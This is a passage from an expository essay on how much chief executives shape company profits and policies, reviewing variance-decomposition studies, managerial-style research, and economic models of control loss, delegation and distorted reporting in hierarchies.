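The estimated CEO effect depends heavily on whether chief executives or companies are added to the analysis first. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, found an effect of 18.0 per cent when they added chief executives last and 52.8 per cent when they added them first. A chief executive who has run a profitable company for fifteen of the twenty years in a sample is hard to distinguish from the company itself, so most of the effect is attributed to whichever is added first.

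Putting the company first is cautious, but it would credit a founder's influence to the company if the founder set its direction and hired successors who shared it. If the same person ran the company throughout, the method could not separate that person's influence from the company's, so researchers leave such companies out. The organisations most like the workshop are therefore the most likely to be missing.

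### Five chiefs with no influence at all

Variance decomposition also shows an apparent CEO effect where none exists. Suppose a company has five chief executives over twenty years, each serving four years, and its return on assets depends entirely on luck. Each year's return is an independent random draw with a variance of 16, so it typically differs from the long-run average by about four percentage points.

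The five chiefs will still have different records, because a four-year average is partly luck. The variance of such an average is a quarter of 16, which is 4. The squared distances of the five averages from their common mean add up, on average, to 4 × 4 = 16. The multiplier is four, not five, because the common mean is calculated from the same five numbers, which brings it closer to them. Each average covers four years, so the differences between the chiefs account for 4 × 16 = 64.

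By the same reasoning, the squared distances of the twenty yearly figures from their mean add up to 19 × 16 = 304 on average. The chiefs therefore "explain" 64/304 = 4/19, or about 21 per cent, of the variation, although none of them had any effect. With ten chiefs the figure would be 9/19, or 47 per cent, and with a new chief every year it would be 100 per cent.

### How much is left after allowing for chance

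Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how much of the measured CEO effect could arise by chance. He first found a CEO effect of 17.7 per cent in American data. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number, left the companies and chief executives as they were, and ran the same analysis a hundred times. The random numbers produced an average CEO effect of 13.3 per cent. He concluded that only about 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in profits could clearly be put down to chief executives.

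When Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise, they got 18.0 per cent from the real data and 11.0 per cent from random numbers. The argument about the five chiefs predicts the second figure almost exactly. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, a difference of 2,228, and dividing 2,228 by the 20,348 yearly profit figures gives 11 per cent.

They objected to the way Fitza subtracted one figure from the other. Chance accounts for all the variation when every profit figure is random but only part of it in real companies, so it must contribute less to the CEO effect than the random numbers suggest. A standard correction, adjusted R-squared, allows for this by subtracting the variation that each added explanation would pick up by luck. It reduces the effect of the five chiefs to exactly zero. In Quigley and Graffin's data it reduced the CEO effect from 18.0 to 13.0 per cent,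 and the effect in the random data to 0.0.

They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives differ after allowing for the noise in their short records. The estimate was 21.8 per cent for the real data and 0.1 per cent for the random numbers.

On this point Quigley and Graffin seem to be right, but they were less successful with another of Fitza's arguments, that luck can persist from one year to the next. A chief executive may take over just as a product developed under her predecessor goes on sale. Mary Barra took over General Motors shortly before it had to recall millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, a problem that went back many years. If good or bad luck lasts about as long as a chief executive's time in office, neither correction can separate it from her influence.

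Quigley and Graffin replied that luck would hide a chief executive's real influence as often as it created a false impression of influence, so it should cancel out over many chiefs. Luck does cancel out in the average, but lasting luck adds to the variance and so makes the CEO effect look larger. If chief executives' real contributions have a variance of 9, and lasting luck unrelated to their ability has a variance of 16, their records will have a variance of 25.

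Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method one uses. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, then used a multilevel model that allows each year's profits to resemble the previous year's, whoever is in charge. They found that Fitza had overstated his case, since a CEO effect remained, but that some recent estimates of a much larger effect were spurious.

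The "CEO in context" technique, which judges chief executives against changing conditions, does produce much larger estimates of their effect. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a much bigger American sample and again found a large effect. But if the technique counts lasting luck as leadership, a bigger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

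Another way to guard against chance is to test predictions on data that were not used to make them. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* covers 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over twenty years, and tests whether knowing the chief executive improves predictions based on information about the company. It made no substantial difference, and close to a hundred other models gave similar results. This is good evidence against a large, easily measured effect, but weaker evidence that chief executives do nothing. If the company information includes last year's profits, it already reflects whatever the chief executive did last year.

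Some of the influence may also come late, though the timing is unclear. A preprint, *Replication Study of “The Use of Variance Decomposition”*, used data from 1999 to 2024 and found that the influence of information about chief executives grew until the third year and then levelled off. But when Quigley and Graffin compared chief executives with profits two or three years later, the CEO effect fell substantially.

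Rönkkö and colleagues' middle position may be the most reasonable. Chief executives probably make some difference to profits, but estimates above 20 per cent probably reflect a good deal of luck.

In Quigley and Hambrick's study of 1,015 American companies, the measured CEO effect on return on assets rose from 7.8 per cent in 1950–1969 to 15.7 per cent in 1990–2009. Part of this rise may come from noisier profits, which inflate the estimate. The unexplained share doubled over the same period, from 23 to 47 per cent. The study's multilevel estimate also rose, from 13.8 to 22.9 per cent, so year-to-year chance cannot explain the whole rise.

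### The chief executive and the rest of top management

A new chief executive usually brings in new people, so it is harder to tell what replacing the head alone would do. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers at American companies between 2004 and 2017. On average across industries, chief executives accounted for 9.8 per cent of the variation in return on assets and the other managers for 7.4 per cent.

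They then separated the managers whom the current chief executive had hired from those she had inherited.

| Share of variation in return on assets | Chief executive | Managers she hired | Managers she inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 9.4% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| Chief executive in her first three years | 14.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Chief executive for more than six years | 12.4% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

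Bolinger and colleagues infer that chief executives gain indirect influence by choosing their teams. If so, a head can change a company without giving many orders, because the managers she appoints may already want what she wants. But the figures would look much the same if the managers she hired had grown in number but not in influence. After six years, few of the managers she inherited remain, so they can't account for much variation. The model also has no separate term for the company, so some of its lasting strengths and weaknesses may appear as the influence of the people who ran it.

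In service industries such as health care and education, the other managers accounted for more of the variation in company results than the chief executive did. This makes it hard to attribute a company's results to its head alone.

### Profits are not conduct

None of these percentages measures how far a head directs an organisation. Suppose that under one chief executive the heater company sells expensive heaters with long guarantees through dealers, and earns 8 per cent on its assets. Her successor closes the dealer network, drops the guarantee and sells cheap heaters online, and the company still earns 8 per cent. Replacing one person has changed almost everyone's job, yet the CEO effect on profit is zero. Competition makes such cases more likely, because rivals copy whatever is profitable and profits converge again.

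A large CEO effect can be equally misleading. A chief executive might leave real authority to the divisions, approve everything they propose, and still get credit for higher profits after a rival's factory burns down. So the dispute over how much CEOs affect profits does little to settle whether a company is an extension of its head. In Pettit's single-spokesperson model, the spokesperson needs to direct the group but need not make it profitable.

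To learn whose aims a company pursues, we need to look at its decisions, such as which companies it buys, how much it borrows and what it spends on research. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, did this by following managers from one company to another. They used data on large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and found slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two companies. If a manager's companies tended to make similar choices, and those choices differed from what would be expected without that manager, this suggested that the manager had a personal style.

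The table gives the share of the variation that Bertrand and Schoar could explain, adjusted for the number of managers. The first column gives the share explained by only the company, the year and measures such as size and earnings.

| Decision or result | Without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding other top managers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies bought | 25% | 28% | 36% |
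| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Borrowing | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Chief executives mattered most for dividends and hardly at all for borrowing. In acquisitions, most of the managers' effect came from executives other than the chief executive, especially division heads and chief operating officers. Some differences between managers were large. Companies in the sample bought an average of about 0.8 other companies a year. When managers were ranked by acquisitions, one a quarter of the way up was associated with about 0.5 fewer purchases a year than expected, and one three quarters of the way up with about 0.4 more.

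Bertrand and Schoar also tested whether managers kept their styles when they changed companies. If the first company had borrowed one percentage point more than expected, the second borrowed about 0.4 points more. The corresponding figure was 0.8 for dividends but only 0.05 for capital investment. In the three years before the manager arrived at the second company, the figures were only 0.02 for borrowing and 0.06 for dividends. This counts against the idea that boards had already changed policy and then hired a manager whose record matched it.

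Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured the causal effect of managers. A board may choose a manager who tends to buy companies when it has already decided to expand. In that case, the manager who carries out the expansion is pursuing the board's aim.

Twenty years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat this work and mostly found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, the results were about as strong as with the real managers. One likely reason is that company policies persist. A company that borrows little this year will probably borrow little next year, so almost any stretch of consecutive years will differ from the company's long-run average. The calculation attributes that difference to whichever manager is listed for those years. Adjusting for the number of managers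 doesn't solve this, because the adjustment assumes that random variation in one year is independent of the year before.

This makes it hard to take the percentages in the table at face value. The problem applies equally to later work that uses the same approach, such as *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020), which found that companies' exposure to market-wide risk varies with their managers. It is less of a problem for the finding that a manager's two companies resemble each other, since lasting policies at one company should not make it resemble another.

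### Chiefs who die, fall ill or retire

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared chief executives' departures for outside reasons with all other departures. A death in a car crash, for example, is not a response to bad results or to the board wanting a new strategy. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 American companies from 1990 to 2007 and counted deaths, health problems and, in some parts of the analysis, ordinary retirements as outside departures.

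If chief executives have strong personal styles, a company that unexpectedly loses one should often change course. Some companies would borrow more and others less, so the average change could be zero even if every company changed a great deal. Fee and colleagues therefore tested whether policy changes varied unusually widely across companies. They found no unusual variation after departures for outside reasons. In the earlier version of their paper, they also found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability.

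After other departures, policies did change by abnormally large amounts. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues took this as evidence that chief executives do affect policy, but in ways the board anticipates when it hires them. They found no evidence that managers carry their styles between employers, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

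These results fit the idea that a listed company's direction comes largely from its board. When the directors want a change, they find someone to make it, and when a chief executive dies unexpectedly, the company mostly carries on as before. But the results don't show that the head has little power, because only the timing of the death is random and the directors still choose the successor. If they were happy with the old strategy, they will look for someone who will continue it. The companies might have changed a great deal under a successor picked at random.

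In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records to compare companies in years when the chief executive was in hospital with other years under the same chief executive. Because nobody new takes over, the board's choice of successor can't explain the difference. They found that these hospital stays had a significant effect on both profitability and investment. The effects were larger when the chief executive was younger, when the company was growing or a family controlled it, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior managers did not have similar effects.

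The Danish study is the best evidence here that the person at the top does something the rest of the organisation can't easily replace. But it measures the effect of a head's absence, not the effect of a new head with different aims. An organisation may perform worse without its head and still pursue the same aims. The fall in investment might mean that the company's plans were the chief executive's own, or only that nobody else had the authority to approve spending.

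Together, the studies of conduct suggest that a listed company's main financial policies usually survive an unplanned change of head, and that larger changes tend to follow when the board wants them. This counts against the view that such a company is just an extension of its chief executive. The workshop may be different, since Quigley and colleagues (2021) found that among Swedish companies, chief executives affected performance more in private firms than in listed ones. But few of the studies include firms as small as the workshop, or firms whose head owns them outright and answers to no board.

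The measures of conduct are also crude. Two companies can spend the same amount on research and develop different products. Jarosiewicz and Ross suggest that a manager's style may be too complex to see in financial statements. A new chief executive might change which customers the company serves and how it treats its staff without altering its debt or dividends.

These studies also do not separate aims from habit. A company that keeps the same level of debt after its chief executive dies may be pursuing a policy, or its finance department may just be renewing the same loans each year. Telling the two apart would require studying companies that unexpectedly lost their chief executive and soon afterwards faced a problem for which they had no routine.

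## How orders and information change between levels: the models

A new chief executive can redirect a company only if its members do what she wants. How far members do so is the second point on which the four views differ. Those who see the organisation as an extension of its head need its members to follow the head's intentions closely. Those who think the company is an agent in its own right similarly need members to carry out its decisions, because a board's decision to buy safer valves achieves nothing if the buyers keep ordering the old ones. Those who see only people with separate aims expect a gap between what leaders intend and what front-line members do. Fictionalists mainly need that gap to be regular enough to predict.

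Economists' models of how this gap arises differ on whether it grows with every level of a hierarchy and whether it pushes the organisation in any particular direction.

### Fractions that multiply

Simon's theory of employment concerned one boss and one worker, who agrees in advance to accept a range of orders. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled a chain of bosses. He assumed that each subordinate fulfils only a fraction of what the immediate superior intends, and that the fraction is the same at every step. The fractions multiply down the chain, so if a manager gets 90 per cent of what she wants from her deputies, and they get 90 per cent from their own subordinates, she gets 81 per cent of what she wants two levels down.

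In a company with seven levels and five subordinates per manager, the front line has 5⁶ = 15,625 workers and is six steps below the head. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the intended work, about 53 per cent (0.9⁶) remains at the front line, so those workers do the intended work of about 8,300 people. If each step keeps 95 per cent, they do the intended work of about 11,500. In general, with s subordinates per manager, n levels and a fraction α kept at each step, the front line does the intended work of (αs)ⁿ⁻¹ people.

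Williamson thought some of this control loss would occur even if everyone wanted what the head wanted. People garble what they pass on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The head's attention is also limited, so when a company adds a level and she has more people under her, she knows less about each of them and gives each less detailed instructions.

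If every manager had 25 subordinates, the same 15,625 workers would need only four levels, with three steps between them. But a manager with 25 subordinates will probably get less of what she wants from each. The flatter company does better only if each step still keeps more than 81 per cent, because three steps at 81 per cent leave the same 0.53.

Control loss can also limit how large a company should grow. Suppose a front-line worker costs £30,000 a year and would bring in £60,000 after the cost of materials if they did exactly what the head intends. Each manager has five direct subordinates and earns 50% more than they do.

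| Levels | Front-line workers | Yearly profit if each step keeps 90% | Yearly profit if each step keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | £0.17m | £0.31m |
| 4 | 125 | £0.15m | £1.1m |
| 5 | 625 | loss of £2.1m | £3.8m |
| 6 | 3,125 | loss of £23m | £11m |
| 7 | 15,625 | loss of £171m | £20m |
| 8 | 78,125 | loss of £1,106m | loss of £75m |

At 90 per cent, each new level multiplies the wage bill by about five but the useful work by only 4.5, so the best size is three levels and 31 people. At 95 per cent, the best size is seven levels and almost 20,000 people. The wages in these examples are invented, but Williamson proved that a best number of levels exists whenever the fraction is below one, and that this number rises with the fraction. In a study of 784 large American manufacturers, *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price found that the drawbacks of size, including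 distorted communication, were associated with slower growth and, less strongly, with lower profits.

Everything in this model depends on the assumption that nobody restores what was lost at an earlier step. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, defend this assumption by arguing that a worker is unlikely to carry out an instruction correctly if his boss received it wrongly. They also reject a rival model by Marris and Mueller, in which monitoring can reduce errors as a message travels, because they argue that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original.

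That seems right about copies, but members of an organisation do more than copy. A joiner who receives an order for a three-legged table will probably ask whether it should have four legs. People can also compare notes with others at their own level. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* shows that these sideways links can limit control loss, and help more when managers have many subordinates, although managers must still keep their influence over people who now also listen to one another. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* compared other remedies in simulations of hierarchies with three to eleven levels. It recommended mentoring for large organisations with low turnover, and dual hierarchies for small organisations and those with high turnover.

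### Workers who cannot tell when someone is watching

A worker may understand an order and still prefer not to carry it out. Suppose a foreman in the heater company's warehouse has five workers, each of whom would give up £10 a day to sit down instead of moving boxes. She can check only one of them each day, so she picks one at random and docks a day's pay if she finds him sitting. A man on £50 a day who sits down has a one in five chance of losing £50, which costs him £10 a day on average. If the wage is more than £50, he will therefore work, and the foreman can get all five men to work by checking one a day.

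The same method can work on the foreman and everyone above her, in which case every step keeps 100 per cent and there is no loss to multiply. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, model this and find that the height of the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being checked. If checks are predictable, for example because the foreman always comes round at three o'clock, the men need to work only then, and Calvo and Wellisz accept that loss of control may limit the firm's size.

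Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that the result needs some bold extra assumptions, and say that a 1981 paper refuted it mathematically. But the two models partly address different problems. Random checks help with an unwilling worker but not with one who has misheard an order. They also require a foreman who can recognise good work. She can see whether a man is moving boxes, but she cannot tell from a glance at a design engineer's desk whether he is working on the right problem.

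### Messages that get worse over time

Williamson's fractions stay the same from year to year. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated what happens when the quality of communication can change, using one superior and one perfectly honest, obedient subordinate. The superior gives the best order her information allows, and the subordinate slightly misunderstands it. She then asks him for the information she will need next time. He slightly misunderstands the question, and she misunderstands part of his answer, so her next order and next question are a little worse.

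They ran the simulation ten times, each for a hundred rounds of decisions. In eight runs control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at an unpredictable moment. In the other two it stayed high for all hundred rounds, but collapsed when they ran the simulation for longer. They conjecture that every organisation will eventually become uncontrollable in this way, even if its environment doesn't change.

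This conclusion is much more worrying than Williamson's, but it depends on a single assumption. In an earlier version, where the subordinate's answers were as good as the superior's questions, control varied but never collapsed. It collapsed when they made the answers deteriorate faster than the questions, by setting the quality of the answers to the quality of the questions raised to the power 1.2. They justified this with experiments showing that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. They also say that the model proves nothing. The model's superior depends entirely on her subordinate for information, whereas a real manager could walk into the warehouse once a month and count the heaters.

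### Paying for what is easy to count

A company can also cause control loss by paying for the wrong thing. Suppose the heater company employs an engineer who installs heaters for eight hours a day. A quick installation takes an hour, and one with a proper safety check takes an hour and twenty minutes. Each installation earns the company £40, and each check saves it another £30 in later repairs and complaints. The company would rather have six careful installations, worth £420, than eight quick ones, worth £320. But it can easily count installations and can't easily tell whether he did the checks, so it pays him £10 per heater. He would lose £20 a day by doing the checks, so he skips them.

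*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) describes loan officers who approve risky loans because their pay depends on the number of loans, and factory workers on piece rates who neglect maintenance. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which several tasks compete for the same person's effort. Their standard result is that the employer should then keep incentives weak on all the tasks, including the ones it can measure well. An engineer on a flat wage, for example, loses nothing by doing safety checks, but also gains nothing by working hard. The employer can also split the job, so that someone else does the checks and has nothing to gain from hurrying.

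Splitting the job is harder when it consists of a single decision, such as how to divide a budget. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that an organisation can then benefit from appointing a manager whose preferences differ from its own. For example, a manager might divide money between sales, which the company measures well, and safety, which it measures badly. The head wants each to get half on average, but also wants the manager to adjust the split using what she knows about the business. A bonus gives the manager a reason to do so. Because the sales figures are more reliable, the head ties more of the bonus to sales, which tempts the manager to spend too much on sales.

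Suppose, for example, that the correlation between measured and real results is 0.9 for sales and 0.5 for safety, and set the other quantities in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's formulas to one. A manager who agrees with the head that the split should be even will give sales about 57 per cent on average. The head does best to appoint someone who would give sales only 40 per cent without a bonus, and the bonus then raises that to exactly 50. The head can also make this manager's sales bonus a little stronger and her safety bonus a little weaker.

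The advantage disappears, and the head should choose someone who agrees with her, if the company's measures are perfect on both sides or useless on both sides, or if the manager knows nothing relevant that the head does not. To gain the advantage, the head must also judge a candidate's real preferences before the appointment, which may be the hardest part in practice. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that their model could explain why some companies that advertise environmental goals hire chief executives who care about them and then pay those executives mostly for financial results. Critics have called this window dressing, and the model does not rule out that some of it is.

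Subordinates whose aims differ from their head's don't necessarily pull the organisation away from what she wants. For example, a manager who cares too much about safety can be the reason the company strikes the balance its head intended.

### Reports that change on the way up

The head's intentions depend on what her subordinates tell her, and they may have reasons to distort it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed person reporting to someone who then makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose the boiler division needs between nothing and £12 million for new machines, and the chief executive thinks every amount in that range equally likely. The division's manager knows the right figure but would always like £1 million more. For both of them, missing their preferred amount by twice as much is four times as bad.

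If the chief executive believed exact figures, a manager whose division needed £6 million would ask for £7 million. She would learn to subtract £1 million, he would learn to add £2 million, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But he can still credibly tell her whether the need is low or high. Suppose "low" means below £4 million and "high" means above it, and she gives him £2 million, the middle of the low range, if he says "low" and £8 million if he says "high". When the true need is £4 million, he would like £5 million, which is equally far from both amounts. He is therefore better off saying "low" when the need is below £4 million and "high" when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

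The manager's reports are therefore honest but vague. Crawford and Sobel proved that in their model the subordinate always reports only which band the truth lies in. They also showed, under further assumptions, that reports are more informative when the two people's preferences are more alike. If the manager wanted only £250,000 more than the right amount, he could credibly distinguish five bands instead of two.

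The chief executive could also let the manager decide, in which case he would always spend £1 million too much. If she relies on his reports, her typical error is about £2 million, so she does better to hand the decision over. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better than relying on reports more generally, provided the conflict of aims is not too large compared with the head's uncertainty. If the chief executive already knew that the division needed between £5 million and £7 million, she could give it £6 million, and her typical error would be less than £0.6 million. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the head worse off unless the conflict is extreme, perhaps because the subordinate then again has a reason to shape his proposals around it.

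However, experts choose what to find out. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns only which action is best for him. If he can only advise, the head discounts advice based on that information, which can give the expert a reason to gather information that is equally useful to both of them.

Most reports also pass through several people. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), each person in a chain decides how much to pass on to the next, knowing what the people above want. When the decision at the top is a choice between two options, a few pivotal people determine how much the chief executive learns, however long the chain is, whereas in Williamson's model the fractions multiply with each added level. If one manager wants to hide the news that a valve leaks, adding three honest managers to the chain makes the report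 neither better nor worse.

Subordinates may also tell the head what she already believes. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) describes Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men", which concerns organisations where bosses judge subordinates' work by opinion because there is no objective measure. If an analyst's findings contradict what the boss thinks, she may doubt his competence or spend time picking through his reasoning. So if she expects a new heater to sell 10,000 units and he finds that it will sell 4,000, he may report 8,000. This can happen even if he is not a flatterer by nature and she values honest reports, because she rewards people whose conclusions seem sensible to her.

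### Why a head may let others decide

Aghion and Tirole explain why subordinates often hold real authority even when the head could take it back. Suppose a division manager looks for investment projects. The best project would earn the company £100,000. His own favourite, which might do more for his career, would earn the company £90,000 on average. The chief executive has a 50 per cent chance of finding the best project herself. When she can overrule him, he expects half his effort to be wasted, so he searches only hard enough to find a project half the time. The company then earns £72,500 on average.

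Now suppose she gives him the right to decide, and he searches harder and finds his favourite 90 per cent of the time. When he finds nothing, he takes her suggestion if she has one. The company earns £86,000 on average, although she can no longer overrule him. If his favourite were worth only £50,000 to the company, it would earn an average of £62,500 if she kept the decision and £50,000 if she gave it away, so she should keep it.

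On this reasoning, heads should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the subordinate but little to themselves, and decisions on which they can trust the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole note that large companies often leave purchasing and short-term investment to their divisions but keep control of advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, because one division's choices in these areas would affect the rest of the company.

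A head who keeps formal authority may still want to use it less. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its head has more subordinates than she can properly supervise. She will approve some poor projects for lack of time, but her subordinates will work harder to find good ones because they know she is too busy to interfere. She might do better still by promising to take time off, but they would not believe her, because she would be tempted to come back and check. Urgency has a similar effect, since a head with a deadline tends to approve whatever her subordinates propose.

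A superior's authority also affects what her subordinates tell her. A subordinate whose aims differ a lot from hers may withhold information while she has the right to decide, because she would use it to overrule him. He has less reason to withhold it once the decision is his.

A head probably cannot really give a decision away within an organisation. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that the head can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation is informal. The division manager will then search hard only if he believes the head will not interfere. Aghion and Tirole think a patient head with many subordinates can earn that belief by overruling people only on important matters.

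Someone who sees the company as an extension of its head can accept most of this. The chief executive would not have chosen the £90,000 project, but she chose the arrangement that produced it, and she did so because that arrangement serves her aims better than the alternative.

### Random and systematic loss

In the company with seven levels, effort equal to that of about 7,300 of its 15,625 front-line workers does not go where the head intended. Whether we can still treat the company as one agent pursuing her aims depends mostly on where that effort goes instead.

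Suppose first that each worker has a 53 per cent chance of doing what the head wants, and that their lapses are independent, as when one misreads a drawing and another has a cold. The number who do as she intends will then typically be within about 60 workers of 8,300. If she changes her order, about the same share will follow the new one. An observer can therefore treat the company as a single agent with the head's aims, and expect it to achieve about half of what it attempts.

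Mistakes in a hierarchy are rarely so independent, because a manager who misunderstands an order passes the mistake on to everybody below. If each instruction has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong each time it passes from a manager to a subordinate, and everyone under that subordinate inherits the error, the average is still 8,300, but the typical variation is about 1,400. The one-agent description still works here, but it is much less reliable, and it will be wrong about whole divisions at a time.

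Losses that all run in the same direction don't average out. The engineers on a bonus of £10 per heater all skip the same check, and hiring a thousand more of them doesn't change the proportion of checks done. An observer who assumes that the company wants safe heaters will keep mispredicting it, and would do better to assume that it wants to install as many heaters as possible. The company may then still behave like one agent, but with an aim that its head doesn't share and might strongly oppose. If the sales and finance departments have bonuses that pull in different directions, as in the heater price war, there may be no single aim that fits the company's behaviour.

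Upward reports can also go wrong in either way. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the chief executive loses detail but is not misled, much like Pettit's robot in poor light. When the manager says "high", £8 million is the right amount on average. The analyst who reports 8,000 heaters instead of 4,000 does more damage if the chief executive believes him, because she then thinks her mistaken belief has been checked. As a result, the company may pursue exactly her aims, but do so badly for years.

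It is simple to test whose aims the engineers are following. If the chief executive sends a memo about safety but leaves the bonus alone, they will probably go on skipping the checks. If she replaces the bonus with a flat wage, many of them will start doing the checks again. They were responding to her all along, through the pay scheme she had approved. A chief executive who understands this still has a good deal of control over what her company does.

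## How closely employees and officials follow the top

The results of control-loss models vary widely with their inputs, above all the fraction of the intended work that survives each step down the hierarchy. Nobody can measure that fraction directly, because it would mean comparing what thousands of people do with what one person wants them to do. Researchers have instead asked narrower questions, such as whether managers can name their company's goals and whether officials pay less for supplies when auditors leave them alone.

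### Who can name the company's priorities

The chief executive of a large American technology company, which Donald Sull and colleagues call Generex, had kept the same five strategic priorities for two years and talked about them regularly. In a staff survey, 97 per cent of her senior leaders said they clearly understood the company's priorities. When Sull and colleagues then asked the same people to list them, only a quarter could name three of the five, and a third could not name any.

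In MIT Sloan Management Review's *No One Knows Your Strategy*, Sull and colleagues report that across 124 organisations, only 28 per cent of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could list three of its priorities. The test was lenient, since everyone had five tries and three correct answers were enough even in a company with five priorities. London Business School's *Why senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities* describes an earlier survey by Sull and Rebecca Homkes, in which about a third of 11,000 managers at more than 400 companies could name the top three.

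In the typical organisation, 51 per cent of the top team could list the priorities, but only 22 per cent of the executives who reported to them could. The second figure is about 43 per cent of the first. If knowledge of the priorities fell by the same proportion at every step, as Williamson's model assumes, fewer than 10 per cent of managers at the next level down would know them, and about 4 per cent at the level below that. The actual decline after the first step was more gradual, so the sharpest drop was between people who attend the top team's meetings and people who don't.

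Even Generex's eleven top executives only partly agreed on the company's priorities. Six could list at least four of the five official priorities, but three could list only one and two could list none. Together, the eleven executives also named eight priorities that were not on the official list.

In the survey, about half of the executives one level below the top team said their boss consistently explained how their goals served the whole company. Another 37 per cent said their boss talked only about the team's own objectives, and 12 per cent said their boss struggled to explain why their priorities mattered. Of the survey's 69 items, consistent explanation was the best predictor of whether people knew the strategy. This is only a correlation, and a clear strategy is probably also easier for bosses to explain.

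Knowing a priority is different from acting on it. Suppose the heater company wants to make fewer repairs under guarantee. An assembly supervisor who can't name this priority might still serve it every day because a memo told him to test each burner twice. The sales director might be able to name it but keep promising dealers such fast deliveries that the factory skips the tests. Sull and colleagues say they measured whether top teams agreed on the priorities, not whether anyone was committed to them, so the figure of 28 per cent doesn't mean that the other 72 per cent were working on something else.

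Knowledge probably matters most when the instructions don't cover a situation. If the factory switches to a burner that the old test doesn't suit, a supervisor who knows what the test was for can devise a new one, while a supervisor who knows only the memo will either run a useless test or stop testing.

Galpin (2023), in *The strategist's view needs to extend beyond planning to execution*, asked 167 executives and managers how well their firms carried out strategy. Fifty-five per cent said ineffectively or very ineffectively, 28 per cent said about average, and 18 per cent said effectively or better. Respondents rated their own firms without a common standard, so their answers are weak evidence of how much of any strategy the firms carried out.

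Two of Galpin's other questions are more informative. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents said that a new strategy took more than two years to implement, while 46 per cent said that their firm went through strategic planning at least every two years. Since these percentages add up to 113, at least 13 per cent of respondents must have given both answers, which means their firms start planning again before they have finished carrying out the last plan. Someone in such a firm who seems to be ignoring the top may be following its previous instructions.

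### Watching the work and counting the results

A superior can check on subordinates by watching how they work, which the management scholar William Ouchi called behaviour control, or by counting what they produce, which he called output control. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a warehouse foreman who uses both. He watches his workers collecting and packing machine parts, asks why they are doing a job a certain way, and sometimes moves them to another job. At the end of the day he checks a record of how much each has done.

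Supervisors in the same company's purchasing department relied more on results. A purchasing officer asked three or four manufacturers to quote a price for a part, considered how reliable each had been, and placed the order. The supervisor needed only to check that the choice kept costs down.

In an earlier study, Ouchi used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to find out whether each kind of control passes from one level to the next, for example whether managers who are judged by results also judge their subordinates by results. This output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels, so how closely managers watched their staff had almost no relation to how closely their own bosses watched them.

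One likely reason is that a target is easy to divide. If a shop has to sell £1 million of goods, its manager can ask each of five departments for £200,000, and each department head can split that among the sales assistants. Watching people can't be divided this way, because a regional director might watch how a shop manager handles suppliers, while the shop manager needs to watch how assistants treat customers. Ouchi concluded that behaviour control depends on local conditions. His research also suggests that managers use output control because they need evidence of performance that others will accept, and use behaviour control where they know which steps lead to a good result.

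Williamson's constant fraction therefore seems too simple, because some kinds of instruction pass down a hierarchy much more accurately than others. But a target can reach the front line intact and still be the wrong one. If the heater company's bonus of £10 per installation passes through three levels unchanged, the engineers will be more likely to skip the safety checks. Ouchi's questionnaires also recorded how control worked at each level, not whether people did what the top intended.

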